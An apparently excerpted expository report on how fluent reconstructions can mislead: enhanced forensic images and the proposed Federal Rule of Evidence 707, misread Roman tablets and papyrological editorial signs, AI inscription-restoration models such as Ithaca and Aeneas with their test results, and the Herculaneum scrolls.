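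The evidence that persuaded the court to call the overlays harmless also looks much weaker now. Terry's sister, who identified the bra at trial, had not recognized it in 1991. Police had given a jail informant a hidden recorder, and on the recording Swinton said only that he was innocent. Joette Katz, who wrote the 2004 opinion, returned to the case years later in an article titled *Junk Science and the Evolution of Criminal Convictions*.

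### From an accurate image to a false conclusion

The enhanced photograph may have been accurate, as the DNA results don't imply that Lucis distorted the bruise. The mark may well have been a bite, since the swabs contained saliva. The mistake was identifying Swinton from the mark. Working out who made a bite mark is also an inverse problem, because skin stretches and swells, so different mouths can leave similar marks. Adding contrast to the photograph can't reveal which mouth made the mark. The DNA could exclude Swinton because it was a different kind of measurement.

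None of the court's six factors covers how often dentists match a mark to the wrong mouth, and Swinton did not challenge bite-mark comparison itself on appeal. The bite on Karazulas's arm tested whether Lucis altered a picture. Testing the conclusion about who made a mark would have required dentists to match marks from many known biters without knowing who had made each one.

Courts examine how experts reach their conclusions, under Frye or Daubert, but a ruling that an image is admissible means only that jurors may consider it. They still have to decide what it proves. In *State of Florida v. Victor Reyes*, examiners had judged six prints on duct tape of "no value" because of blurring and smudging. An abstract from the US Office of Justice Programs describes how a forensic analyst then enhanced the images and obtained a palm print. The judge admitted the print, but the jury acquitted Reyes.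 According to CRN's *Digital Photos Pose Issues In Court*, jurors mainly thought the print didn't prove he was the killer, and the legitimacy of the enhancement didn't decide the verdict.

### Proposed Rule 707

In US federal courts, Rule 702 requires expert testimony to help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, use reliable methods and apply them reliably to the case. The requirements are less clear when someone without expertise presents a machine's output. Solum (2026), in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, reprints law professor Jeffrey Bellin's observation that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator.

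Proposed Rule 707 was meant to close this gap. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* reproduces the text published for comment in August 2025. The rule would cover "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert and that would fall under Rule 702 if it came from a witness. A court could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The output of "simple scientific instruments" would be exempt. The Justice Department cast the only vote against publishing the draft, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* (2025).

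Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafted the rule, gives the example of a facial recognition result presented by someone who merely "pressed the button". *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) doesn't discuss enhanced video, which is a harder case because a lawyer could argue that a picture isn't an opinion and that Rule 702 therefore doesn't apply. But if an artist drew in the missing pixels from experience of similar scenes, the drawing would be an opinion about what the camera failed to record, and pixels from a learned program have much the same basis.

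Even in federal court, the rule would not have affected a case like Puloka's, because the defense called an expert. It might not have covered Swinton's overlays either, since Karazulas was an expert witness, though not on the software.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Commenters disagreed about whether the problem exists yet. One contributor to the U.S. Courts' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) had searched the case law and found no attempt to offer generative AI's conclusions without an expert. Furman reports that the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, among others, consider it a present problem, especially in criminal cases. Both sides could be right, because there may be no published ruling on evidence that nobody objects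 to.

Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, made a similar objection to the rule's scope. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) supports the rule's goals but argues that its text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. For example, parties might take the rule as permission to replace an expert with a printout.

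Some commenters wanted to require an expert in every case, while others thought unbiased validation tests could establish reliability without one. Under the committee's May 2026 redraft, the party offering the evidence would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, but in exceptional circumstances a court could rely on other proof. The redraft also replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" and requires advance notice to the other side.

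The committee decided not to publish the new version for comment until it had consulted technology experts. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Overley's *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (2026) reported that the committee was also considering the results of a survey of nearly 1,000 judges. The committee scheduled its next meeting for October 15 in Boston, according to PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*. That fall, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. As of late 2026, federal judges still have to work with the existing rules.

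The committee is holding a separate draft on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), in reserve. Under it, anyone who alleges that generative AI fabricated an item "in whole or in part" would first need evidence of it. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. The committee has seen little need for the rule so far, since only fifteen judges in a federal survey reported dealing with deepfake issues. The words "in part" could matter for enhanced video, because a genuine recording might contain generated detail.

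Wilbur (2026) reported in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that Ontario's Civil Rules Committee was also drafting rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes and expected to have the text in November.

### Originals, logs and repeat tests

The explanatory note to the redrafted Rule 707 isn't binding, but judges can use much of it even without the rule. It advises them to consider whether a system's training data represent the people involved in the case, and whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances. Tests on studio footage would be weak evidence that a system works on a dark, shaky phone video. Judges should also find out what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether someone else can reproduce or audit the output. The note recommends considering whether anyone independent of the developer has tested the system, and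 whether the opposing side has enough information about how it works.

If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the note advises judges to exclude the result in most cases. An expert can overcome this by showing how developers trained the system and producing validation studies that found a low error rate. When a judge does admit AI evidence, the note suggests warning jurors not to assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it.

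The first practical requirement for an image examiner is to keep the original unchanged and work on a copy saved in a format that doesn't discard detail. The judges in Hayden's case could look at the bed sheet, and Palmbach could put the untouched photograph next to the enhanced one.

The examiner also needs to log every step and setting. If Weddle had recorded how far he enlarged and rotated the teeth, another examiner could have checked whether the fit depended on those choices. With a learned program, the log should include the model version, because the developer may later replace it. Some programs start from random noise, so the examiner should also save the random starting value.

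The trial court in Hayden's case found that another expert could easily duplicate Berg's results with a different camera and suitable software. Such a repeat is most informative when the second examiner starts from the original and doesn't know what the first one concluded. If the first examiner's log is used only afterwards, to explain any differences, the repeat can also reveal choices the first examiner made without realizing it.

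## Misread ancient tablets and the editorial signs that record doubt

Editors of ancient texts also need originals, records of what they added, and colleagues who repeat the work. A scholar reading worn letters fills the gaps from experience, much as a trained program does, and can produce a fluent text that nobody wrote. This happened with two small tablets, one lead and one wooden, and each misreading took about 90 years to correct.

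### A Christian letter from Bath

In *Voices from the Sacred Spring*, Tomlin describes how scholars read two scratched sheets of lead that excavators found around 1880 in the Roman hot spring at Bath. The capital letters on one sheet were recognizable but made no sense. A. H. Sayce, an expert on Assyrian writing, read them as a message about a man called Quintus who had bathed someone named Vilbia. Then Zangemeister, a German specialist in ancient handwriting, worked out from a photograph that the writer had reversed the letters of each word. The text was a curse on whoever had stolen "Vilbia", followed by the names of ten suspects.

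For more than twenty years, nobody could read the script on the other sheet. E. W. B. Nicholson, the head of Oxford's Bodleian Library, published it as a fourth-century Christian letter in *Vinisius to Nigra* (1904). In his version, a clergyman called Vinisius told a woman named Nigra that her husband's faults were well known, urged her to be strong in Jesus, and warned her about a heretic visiting Bath. Some scholars were unconvinced, and the editors of the standard collection of Roman inscriptions from Britain decided that the marks only imitated writing. But a bibliography of Celtic-Latin literature still lists Vinisius as its earliest author, ahead of St Patrick.

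Roger Tomlin, a Roman historian, had been deciphering more than a hundred other tablets that archaeologists recovered from the spring in 1979. When he looked at the photographs in Nicholson's edition, he recognized New Roman Cursive, the everyday handwriting of the fourth century, which was virtually unknown in Nicholson's day. Nicholson had read the tablet the wrong way up and invented a script to suit what he saw. *Cursing and curse tablets in the Roman West* (2026), a review article, adds that he had both sides upside down.

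The tablet has been missing since 1939, but Nicholson's working photographs survived. Tomlin used them to recover much of another curse on a thief, "whether boy or girl, whether man or woman". He published the correction in 1994 under Nicholson's title.

Tomlin doesn't explain why Nicholson settled on a Christian letter, but when a reader invents the script, expectations can easily shape the reading. Handwriting acts as the forward model because it determines which marks the words produce. If a reader can assign letters to the shapes after seeing them, three different shapes can spell "cat", "dog" or "sun". A longer text allows fewer readings, as long as each shape stands for the same letter throughout.

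Tomlin had expectations too, because he knew the wording from other curses. In one, a man called Docilianus cursed the thief of his hooded cloak, "whether man or woman, whether slave or free". Tomlin's reading is still much better supported than Nicholson's, because his knowledge of the script and the formula came from texts other than the tablet he was trying to read. Scholars had learned the script largely from papyri found in Egypt, and the formula appears on many tablets from Roman Britain.

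### The ox of Tolsum

The second tablet came from a mound at Tolsum, in the northern Netherlands. Roman writers coated such boards with wax and wrote in it with a pointed stylus. The wax is gone, according to the Fries Museum's *The Tolsum Writing-Tablet*, but the writer pressed hard enough to mark the wood underneath.

In 1917, C. W. Vollgraff published a reading of the Tolsum tablet with *bovem*, "ox", in the fourth line and *emi teste*, roughly "I bought, with ... as witness", in the fifth. He concluded that a Roman and a local man had traded an ox. Because a sale needs something sold, reading "I bought" may have helped him see an ox in the scratches. His version became the standard text, as *Exit bos frisica, The Tolsum tablet and Roman law* (2009) notes, and entered a collection of Roman legal documents.

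Historians valued the tablet partly because the Frisians had revolted in AD 28 over a tax on ox hides. The revolt probably didn't give Vollgraff the idea of an ox, since he dated the tablet to AD 116, according to Livius' *Tolsum writing tablet*.

A group at Oxford re-examined the text in 2007 to get a clearer reading of the date, according to eSAD, the university project that supplied the images. Photographs lit from different directions brought out the scratches, and software made the wood grain less visible. De la Flor, Jirotka and colleagues (2010) filmed the scholars at work and recorded in *Transforming Scholarly Practice* how the group dropped the ox from its reading.

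One scholar suspected that an oddly shaped letter in *teste* was an R, which would make the word *res*, "thing", and remove the reference to a witness. The group then turned to a shape that Vollgraff had read as A in one place and as E everywhere else. An E in this style of handwriting is normally two vertical strokes, and the tablet had several good examples. If the other shape was also an E, the writer had used two kinds of E and almost no As, which is very unlikely in Latin. The group decided that the shape was an A, even though it looked like a fourth-century A and they thought the tablet was from the first century.

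Slides in *Interpreting Ancient Documents* (Tarte, 2011) show that reading an A also solved other problems. Three of the readings, with an asterisk for each doubtful letter, were QU\*DR\*TUS, \*CTUM and \*D QUEM. Putting A in every gap gives the name Quadratus, *actum* ("transacted") and *ad quem* ("to whom"). The 1917 text had E or L in these places, and Vollgraff had read *bovem* where the new reading has *quem*. The reasons given in the slides for choosing A are "makes a known name" and "occurs in legal documents", so the new reading also relied on expectation. But a letter that fits several words is less likely to do so by chance than a guess made to fit one word.

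The images helped, but the main argument against the ox reading was about the alphabet. De la Flor and colleagues found that the scholars could collaborate without sophisticated image processing. It mattered more that specialists in different fields could look at the same enlarged picture, point to strokes and draw alternatives on paper.

Bowman, Tomlin and Worp published the tablet as an acknowledgment of a debt in *Emptio bovis Frisica* (2009). The lender appears to be Carus, a slave of Julia Secunda, and the date is February AD 29.

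This reading is not certain either. The year depends on the name of a consul, Fufius, and one scholar said during the filming that he had never seen an F like the one in that name. He also wondered why the writer had named only one of the year's two consuls. The English translation in *The "Frisian Ox Sale"* has eleven question marks, including one after Carus and one after the day of the month. Livius lists several open questions, but its translation omits these question marks and prints a place name, Giricaemium, where the translation in *The "Frisian Ox Sale"* has only dots.

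No second copy of the document has settled the matter, but the debt reading is more credible than the ox reading because it requires fewer strange letters and matches known legal wording.

### Guessing the word before reading the letter

Nicholson and Vollgraff both let an idea of the text guide what they saw, which was not unusual. Herbert Youtie, who read papyri at the University of Michigan for more than thirty years, thought nobody could read a damaged text any other way. In *The Papyrologist*, Youtie (1963) quotes the Italian scholar Giorgio Pasquali, who held that a reader can't be sure of a letter without first guessing the word, or of a word without some idea of the sentence.

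*Text and Context in Transcribing Papyri* (Youtie, 1966) describes how a reader transcribes a papyrus. The reader deciphers what is clear, forms an idea of what the writer meant, predicts the next unclear word and checks whether the ink fits. If it doesn't, the reader tries another word. As more of the text becomes legible, the reader's idea of the whole may change, and words that seemed secure may need rereading. The work is finished when the writing and the supposed meaning match.

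In this report's terms, the reader alternates between a prior and a check for data consistency. This process has the same weakness as machine reconstruction because, as Youtie recognized, true and false readings come from the same mental process, and they can feel equally satisfactory. He still called consistency of meaning the surest guarantee of correctness available. It is necessary but not sufficient, since the reading of the tablet as the sale of an ox made sense and stood for 90 years, even though it was wrong.

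A single misread numeral can mislead editors. In 1952, editors published a census return from Roman Egypt in which a man declared a wife and several children. They read the age of one son, who had a different mother, as 16, which placed him between his older and younger half-siblings. They suggested that the man had had two wives at once, which one ancient historian said Egyptians could do. Two years later, someone re-examined the worn numeral and read 36. That made the son the eldest by eight years and presumably the child of an earlier marriage, so the return was no longer evidence of polygamy.

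Youtie insisted that outside knowledge could suggest a reading but never replace reading the text itself. Two papyrologists had read different consuls' names on a papyrus in Cairo, one dating it to AD 307 and the other to 310, and neither could see what the other saw. A third scholar declared the date illegible and chose 307 because it agreed with the ancient historian Eusebius. Youtie objected that this would not settle the date until someone could read the names of the consuls of 307 on the papyrus.

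Youtie also held that every competent reader can see a true reading once it has been pointed out. It is sensible to demand this of anyone who proposes a new reading, but it helps less in a dispute, because he concludes that a scholar who persistently can't see the right reading lacks skill. To apply that rule, someone must already know which reading is right.

### Underdots, brackets and dots

Since 1931, papyrologists have had a shared set of signs, the Leiden conventions, for showing readers how much of a printed text is on the object. Here is an invented line:

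MARCUS SOLD [THE] ḄOX TO ...US

The editor read the plain letters without recording any doubt. Square brackets mean the surface is missing, so the editor supplied THE from the sense and the size of the hole, with no ink to support it. The dot under the B means some ink survives, but not enough to identify the letter. An upright stroke with part of a bar at the top might belong to a B or an F, and an editor who thought Marcus sold animals could print F̣OX from the same marks. The three dots before US stand for traces of about three letters that the editor could see but not read. Three dots inside square brackets would mean about three letters were lost altogether.

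The editorial signs distinguish what was observed from what was filled in using prior knowledge more clearly than anything in the enhanced video from the Puloka trial, where recorded and generated edges looked alike. Papyrologists have since used the signs for text from a Herculaneum scroll that nobody had physically unrolled.

A dot under a letter means that the editor read it partly from the surviving ink and partly from what the context led them to expect. In *Guidelines for Editing Papyri*, which an international committee presented in 2022, Fournet, Ast and colleagues quote an older papyrologist's saying that "the dot is the papyrologist's conscience". They give an invented tax receipt as an example. The first four letters of a name are damaged, and the rest would fit either Cornelius or Aurelius. The editor chooses Cornelius because a father's name follows and other documents mention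 a Cornelius with that father, but still puts dots under the four damaged letters.

Restorations in brackets should be as probable as possible. Under the guidelines, editors should move doubtful ones to the commentary or add a question mark. Standard phrases are the easiest to restore. In *Slavery on the Northern Frontier*, Meyer, Mullen and Tomlin used several techniques to read an almost illegible tablet recording the sale of an enslaved person, from Vindolanda, a Roman fort in northern England. They restored lost wording from more complete sales documents found elsewhere in the empire. Standard phrases couldn't supply the buyer's name, so they turned to the history and archaeology of the site, which suggested that the buyer was probably the fort's commander.

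### Inspection, photographs and rereading

The signs describe what one editor saw, so the quality of the inspection matters. When Tomlin reads a lead tablet, he shines a light across it to catch the tiny furrow and ridge left by the stylus. Only part of each letter shows at any one angle, so he keeps turning the tablet and remembering what he has just seen. He draws the text letter by letter over a photograph. Where one stroke crosses another, he can sometimes tell which the writer made first. Rubbing chalk into the scratches makes them easier to photograph, but it also brings out accidental damage that can look like writing.

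Photographs let other people check the result. Nicholson deserves some credit for printing a facsimile, because his mistake would have been much harder to correct without it. Under the 2022 guidelines, editors should publish images that cover the texts as fully as possible, with permanent links to online versions. Youtie reports that a papyrus was published in 1929 as a list of religious festivals for which priests received pay. In 1951, a scholar studied a photograph of it and found that it was a record of the days on which a goldsmith's or silversmith's apprentice had worked or been idle.

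A rereading also needs its own record. In a handwritten note that Worp (2000) published in *Youtie's "Guidelines"*, Youtie told a younger colleague to state whether anyone had checked a correction against the papyrus itself and, if so, who. But the 2026 review of work on curse tablets quotes the classicist Eleanor Dickey's complaint that the tablets' editors still don't properly record where their readings come from. The review also praises Tomlin's own 2024 edition of tablets from Uley but points out that it lacks the usual notes on alternative readings.

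### How often are undotted letters wrong?

The Tolsum and Bath editions came out before the Leiden signs were introduced in 1931, so their errors are not failures of the signs. But Youtie, who worked with the signs for decades, warned that editors had many times printed a text as obviously correct that later proved partly or wholly false. He added that editors disagree about which letters deserve dots, and that even a single editor places them differently from one day to the next. Where two editors agree on the words but not on the dots, he advised trusting the words.

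The rules differ on when to underdot a letter. Papyri.info, the main online database of papyri, defines underdotted letters as including those that are ambiguous out of context. Under the 2022 guidelines, editors should not dot a letter that is ambiguous by nature, such as a Greek gamma that looks just like a tau in some later handwriting. The reading of an undotted letter may therefore depend on context.

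Youtie gives no error rate for undotted letters. Papyrologists collect corrections in a running list, which had reached three volumes and 1,100 pages by 1962. The list shows that errors are common enough to matter, but it can't provide a rate because it doesn't count the letters that someone rechecked and found correct. It also includes proposals that nobody has confirmed on the papyrus. Scholars are more likely to recheck a passage that looks strange, so the list probably misses plausible mistakes most often.

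Papyri that survive in two copies could be used to measure how accurately editors read. An editor would transcribe the damaged copy, with the usual dots and brackets, before seeing the better one. Comparing the transcription with the better copy would give separate error rates for plain, dotted and bracketed letters, though differences between the copyists would have to be set aside. The test should also count errors of meaning, because correcting 16 to 36 in a census return changes only one numeral but eliminates a supposed second wife.

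## Ithaca and Aeneas: filling gaps in inscriptions with language models

When part of an inscribed stone breaks off, no trace of its letters remains. An editor who prints a restoration in square brackets can rely only on the surrounding words, the size of the gap and knowledge of other texts. A proposal is consistent with the data if it fills the space and fits the letters on either side. The 24 letters of the Greek alphabet can fill a six-letter gap in about 191 million ways (24⁶), so these conditions exclude very little, and the rest of the choice depends on the prior.

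Knowing the language reduces millions of candidates to a handful, but the wrong ones may still be good Greek or Latin. In *Text Restoration of Ancient Documents with Language Models*, Zhang, Caraffa and colleagues (2026) hid passages in medieval property deeds from Bologna and had several models restore them. In one deed, the grantors and "our ......*bus*" promise to defend the other party's right to some land. The hidden letters were *heredi*, making *heredibus*, "heirs". Google DeepMind's Aeneas, a model for Latin inscriptions that the researchers had retrained on such deeds, proposed *fratri*, making *fratribus*, "brothers". Both fit the six-letter gap, and an expert in old documents found "brothers" acceptable in grammar and context, but the two words bind different people to the promise.

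### From Ithaca to Aeneas

Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues (2022) introduced Ithaca, the earlier system, for Greek inscriptions in *Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks*. They trained it on inscriptions from the seventh century BC to the fifth century AD, repeatedly hiding up to half of a text and adjusting the network to predict the missing letters. They kept some of the 78,608 inscriptions in the full collection for testing. A user enters the surviving text with a dash for each lost letter, and Ithaca returns 20 proposals ranked by probability. For six missing letters in an Athenian inscription, its first proposal completed the word for "alliance", matching the accepted text. Lower-ranked proposals included "assembly" and a word for a treaty with a foreigner, both typical of Athenian decrees.

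Ithaca also estimates an inscription's region of origin and date. It chose the right region out of 84 for 70.8% of test inscriptions. Its dates were an average of 29.3 years from the historians' ranges, though the median was three years.

Assael and colleagues used Ithaca to date a group of Athenian decrees whose date is disputed. Historians had traditionally dated them before 446/5 BC because of the shape of the letter sigma, but recent work puts many of them in the 420s. The researchers removed the decrees from the training data, and Ithaca then dated them to 421 BC on average. Ithaca works from typed text, so the shape of the carved letters can't have influenced its estimate directly. The estimate is still only partly independent, because historians supplied the dates of all the other inscriptions Ithaca learned from.

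Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025) describes Ithaca's successor, Aeneas, which was trained on more than 176,000 Latin inscriptions. Aeneas also accepts a photograph, but uses it only to estimate where the inscription came from. It restores missing text from the transcription alone, so it can't use half a letter at the edge of a break unless an editor has transcribed it. Aeneas identifies the right province out of 62 for 72% of inscriptions and dates texts to within 13 years of the historians' ranges. For the emperor Augustus's account of his own achievements, its date estimate had two peaks, one in the last decade BC and a larger one between AD 10 and 20, which match the two sides of an old debate. Yannis Assael, who co-led the work, called this approach "a new way of modeling historical uncertainty" in Science News' *AI reveals new details about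 a famous Latin inscription*.

Aeneas can also fill gaps of unknown length. It retrieves parallels, which are inscriptions with similar wording or origins. To find them, it converts each inscription into a list of numbers, so that similar inscriptions get similar lists, and returns the inscriptions whose lists match most closely. Google DeepMind has since rebuilt Ithaca on the same design.

### Hiding letters that survive

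The developers of both systems tested restoration by hiding surviving letters in inscriptions the model had not trained on, then comparing its proposals with the hidden text. For Ithaca, Assael and colleagues hid between one and ten letters at a time. The model's first proposal was exactly right in 61.8% of cases, and the right answer was among its 20 proposals in 78.3%. For Aeneas, Google DeepMind reports that the right answer was among 20 proposals in 73% of cases with gaps of up to ten characters, and in 58% when the model wasn't told the gap's length.

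Accuracy drops quickly as gaps get longer. Zhang and colleagues measured this for the version of Aeneas they had retrained on the Bologna deeds:

| Hidden passage | First proposal right | Right answer among first ten |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 characters, length given | 72.3% | 87.4% |
| More than 7 characters, length given | 29.1% | 35.0% |
| Up to 7 characters, length not given | 42.0% | 69.2% |
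| More than 7 characters, length not given | 6.1% | 18.5% |

A ranked list of ten proposals therefore helps mainly with short gaps. For a long gap of known length, all ten are wrong about two times in three.

Ithaca's published scores cover only gaps of up to ten letters, which make up 83% of the gaps in its data. McGovern, Dolganov and colleagues (2026) tested longer gaps in *Apollo Restore*, which introduces a larger model for all kinds of ancient Greek. They used 1,482 inscriptions that share no run of 25 letters with the collection behind Ithaca. Ithaca's 20 proposals included the right answer for 43.0% of gaps of up to ten letters, and for 24.1% when gaps ran up to 20 letters and every length counted equally. Apollo Restore scored 61.0% and 39.3%. McGovern and colleagues argue that earlier tests inflate scores because they consist mostly of very short gaps. This is only partly fair to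 Ithaca, whose developers gave each length from one to ten letters equal weight, but they did exclude the longer gaps, which are the ones editors most need help with.

Scores also depend on which inscriptions the testers choose. Cullhed and Thörn Cleland (2026), in *Stoicheia*, tested three models on the same 3,000 gaps from Ithaca's test set. Ithaca's first proposal was right 63.0% of the time, compared with 64.0% for the newer Greek model built on Aeneas and 74.5% for their own model, Stoicheia. On six inscriptions published too recently for any of the models to have trained on them, the scores were 48.4%, 53.0% and 64.4%. Memorization probably doesn't explain most of the drop, because Stoicheia had not trained on the first set either. The six inscriptions may be harder, and the gaps in the two tests were prepared differently.

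General-purpose models did worse than specialized ones in these studies. In *Ithaca Revisited*, Locaputo, Brunello and colleagues (2026) found that Ithaca substantially outperformed GPT-5, even when GPT-5 received retrieved examples. McGovern and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 15.1% on 200 gaps in papyri, while Apollo Restore scored 44.7%. Newer general-purpose models may do better.

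### Historians with and without a model

Assael and colleagues had two graduate students of ancient history restore hidden letters, first with only a searchable copy of the training texts and then with Ithaca's 20 proposals as well. The proposals raised their accuracy from 25.3% to 71.7%, about ten points above that of Ithaca's first proposal. The students evidently found it much easier to recognize the right restoration than to think of it. If the right answer was on their lists as often as in the full test, they picked it out about nine times in ten.

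The students' unaided score is weak evidence of what a specialist can do. They averaged 50 restorations in two hours, less than two and a half minutes each, and Assael and colleagues stress that the trial was not a direct contest between historians and the machine. With so few restorations, the lead of students using Ithaca over Ithaca alone is also uncertain, but their gain over working unaided is too large to be due to chance.

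The Aeneas trial was larger, with 23 historians and 60 inscriptions from the test set. The historians first restored, dated and located the texts on their own, then worked either with Aeneas's parallels or with both its parallels and its predictions. Google DeepMind reports that historians did best with both. If they returned to texts they had already attempted, some of the improvement could have come from seeing those texts a second time.

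McGovern and colleagues timed experts working on damaged documents, half of them with Apollo Restore and half without. The model saved an average of 1.3 minutes per text, but it sped up work on only 11 of 20 texts. Experts with the model also made several secure restorations that others had missed.

### Real gaps and editors' conjectures

The letters hidden for testing come from passages that survived well enough for someone to read them, and real damage may fall elsewhere. In the Bologna deeds, the gaps that editors felt able to restore had a median length of 6 characters, while the gaps of roughly known length that they left open had a median of 9. The text around a real gap is often damaged too. Cullhed and Thörn Cleland warn against treating scores on artificial gaps as the expected performance on a damaged document.

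When a model is tested on real gaps, the only available answers are editors' restorations. Assael and colleagues ran Ithaca on an Athenian inscription with 378 missing letters, used a respected edition as the ground truth, and counted 45 mistakes. Ithaca could have been right and the edition wrong in some of those cases, and both could be wrong in some places where they agree.

McGovern and colleagues treat such a comparison as a measure of agreement. On real gaps in inscriptions, Apollo Restore's first proposal matched the editor's in 47.8% of cases, and Ithaca's did in 19.4%. They then showed experts the cases where Apollo Restore and the editor disagreed, without revealing which reading was which. For inscriptions, the experts preferred the editor's reading in 56.3% of judgments and the model's in 19.8%, and rated the two equal in 16.8%. For papyri, the researchers report that the model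 was at least as good as the editors 77% of the time, but that figure includes the 63% of cases where it gave the same answer as the editor. They acknowledge that the experts judged whether readings were plausible, not whether they were correct.

The training data also includes editors' conjectures, because Assael and colleagues kept the text inside square brackets to have more to train on. If a phrase survives on one stone and editors have restored it by analogy on three others, the model trains on four examples of the phrase, with no brackets to mark the restorations. If it then proposes the phrase for a fifth stone, its confidence comes partly from the editors' guesses. For the same reason, some of the letters treated as surviving in the hidden-text test may be conjectures.

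Historians call the habit of treating restorations as facts "history from square brackets". Assael and colleagues reply that Ithaca avoids this because it offers suggestions for a scholar to consider, not certainties, and that editors' conjectures are reasonable examples of what it should produce. This is a fair answer about how to use a single proposal, but it doesn't make the proposals' probabilities less dependent on past editors. McGovern and colleagues write that Apollo Restore is never shown scholarly restorations during training, but they fill in existing restorations before hiding new passages, so the conjectures remain in the surrounding text.

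A model trained on an edited inscription may repeat the editor's readings, which makes it useless as a second opinion on that inscription. This problem affects about 80% of Ithaca's collection. Cullhed and Thörn Cleland therefore trained ten versions of their restoration model, each with a different tenth of the documents left out, so that an editor can pick a version that has never seen the text in question. That version will still have learned editors' shared habits from the documents it trained on.

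### Common formulas and unusual wording

All these models do best where the wording is predictable. In the Bologna deeds, the retrained Aeneas got 68.4% of hidden passages right in the opening formulas, 50.1% in the main text and 40.9% in notaries' summary notes, the least standardized part. The notes are also rarer, so the model had fewer examples to learn from, which may explain some of the difference.

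A plausible restoration of a name can still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues hid most of the name of a witness's father, Gierard, and Aeneas suggested Dominic, Lambert and Rambert. They praise these suggestions as plausible, and they are, but any of them would give a historian tracing families in Bologna the wrong father. Apollo Restore's training similarly affects its choice of words. Two experts noticed that it favored restorations more typical of papyri than of inscriptions, and in one text it treated a word for street paving as meaning bedding.

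If a stone once carried an unusual phrase, the most probable restoration will replace it with the usual one. Anyone who later searches the edited texts may count that restoration as another example of the usual phrase. Cullhed and Thörn Cleland write of such a restoration, "The danger is not that it is wrong but that it is fluent." They add that scholars have long experience with conjectures and forgeries.

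A blogger makes a related complaint in *The emperor's new clothes* (2025). To demonstrate Aeneas, its developers hid the words *loci pro* in the inscription on an undamaged altar from Mainz. The word *pro* belongs to the phrase *pro salute*, "for the health of". Aeneas made five proposals, and the second was correct. But in one large database, *pro* comes before *salute* in 2,920 of 2,976 cases, so a student could have supplied that word. The altar also names the consuls of AD 211, but Aeneas dated it to 214.

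The blogger's objection that the altar was undamaged is weak, because testing a restoration against a known answer requires a complete text. The other objections are stronger. A restoration that a simple word count can supply doesn't show that anyone needs the model, and a list of consuls gives a better date than a statistical estimate.

### Parallels as evidence

For the Mainz altar, the top parallel was an altar from AD 197, found nearby and dedicated to the same goddesses by an officer of the same rank. The blogger suspects that an ordinary search for the goddesses or the stock phrase would have found it. That is probably true here, but such searches can miss relevant texts when the wording differs or damage has removed the search terms.

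A parallel is a real inscription, so a historian can look it up and read it. It can show that a phrase was in use at the right time and place, but not that the phrase stood on this stone. Aeneas draws its proposals and its parallels from the same collection, so a parallel isn't independent evidence of what the gap contained. A better check would also look for parallels to the rival readings. If promises on behalf of brothers were common in Bologna, the expert would have less reason to accept "heirs" just because it is a familiar formula.

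Google DeepMind reports that Aeneas increased historians' confidence, and quotes one who said its parallels "completely changed my perception of the inscription". That change is good only if the new perception was correct, and the company's account doesn't cover how confidence changed when the model was wrong. Testers could measure this by giving historians a false proposal, such as "brothers", and genuine parallels for it, then counting how many reject the proposal.

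A proposal is easier to check when the damaged text contains evidence for it. McGovern and colleagues gave six experts a tax receipt from Roman Egypt that had lost the name of the man who issued it. Three of the four who worked without Apollo Restore failed to restore the name. The two who worked with the model both restored it as Germanos, the model's first proposal, and they could confirm this from his signature on the receipt. The Bologna deed contains a similar clue, the phrase "our heirs", which appears intact earlier in the same sentence.

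## The Herculaneum scrolls: reading ink nobody could see

Ithaca and Aeneas propose letters where the original writing is lost. The Herculaneum scrolls still have their ink, but it is black on blackened papyrus and hidden inside the rolls. The eruption of Mount Vesuvius in AD 79 buried a villa in the Roman town of Herculaneum and carbonized its library. Excavators found the scrolls in the 1750s, and later attempts to unroll them broke many into fragments. Hundreds are still rolled up.

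In *Complete virtual unwrapping and reading of a rolled Herculaneum papyrus*, Angelotti, Parsons and colleagues (2026) estimate that 179 of the closed scrolls may be complete or nearly so, with 21,000 to 36,000 columns of writing between them. Every text that scholars have identified in the collection so far is unknown from any other source, so an overseer can't check a reading against another copy.

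### Carbon on carbon

An X-ray scan can show ink if the ink affects X-rays differently from the material under it, as metal does. Software had already recovered two columns of Hebrew from a charred scroll found at En-Gedi, whose ink probably contained metal. The Herculaneum scribes mostly wrote with soot, which is almost pure carbon, and charred papyrus is largely carbon too. *EduceLab-Scrolls* (Parsons, Parker and colleagues, 2023) reports that processing Herculaneum scans in the traditional way produced a blank page.

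The ink gives only a weak signal in X-ray scans, and that signal varies from scroll to scroll. If soot and papyrus affected X-rays identically and the ink left the surface unchanged, the writing would lie entirely in the scanner's null space and no software could recover it. But the ink forms a layer about 5 to 10 micrometres thick (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre), which changes the texture of the surface. Some inks also contain traces of heavier elements. Parsons and colleagues cite a survey of 38 fragments in which phosphorus coincided with the ink in five, iron in three, copper in three and lead in two.

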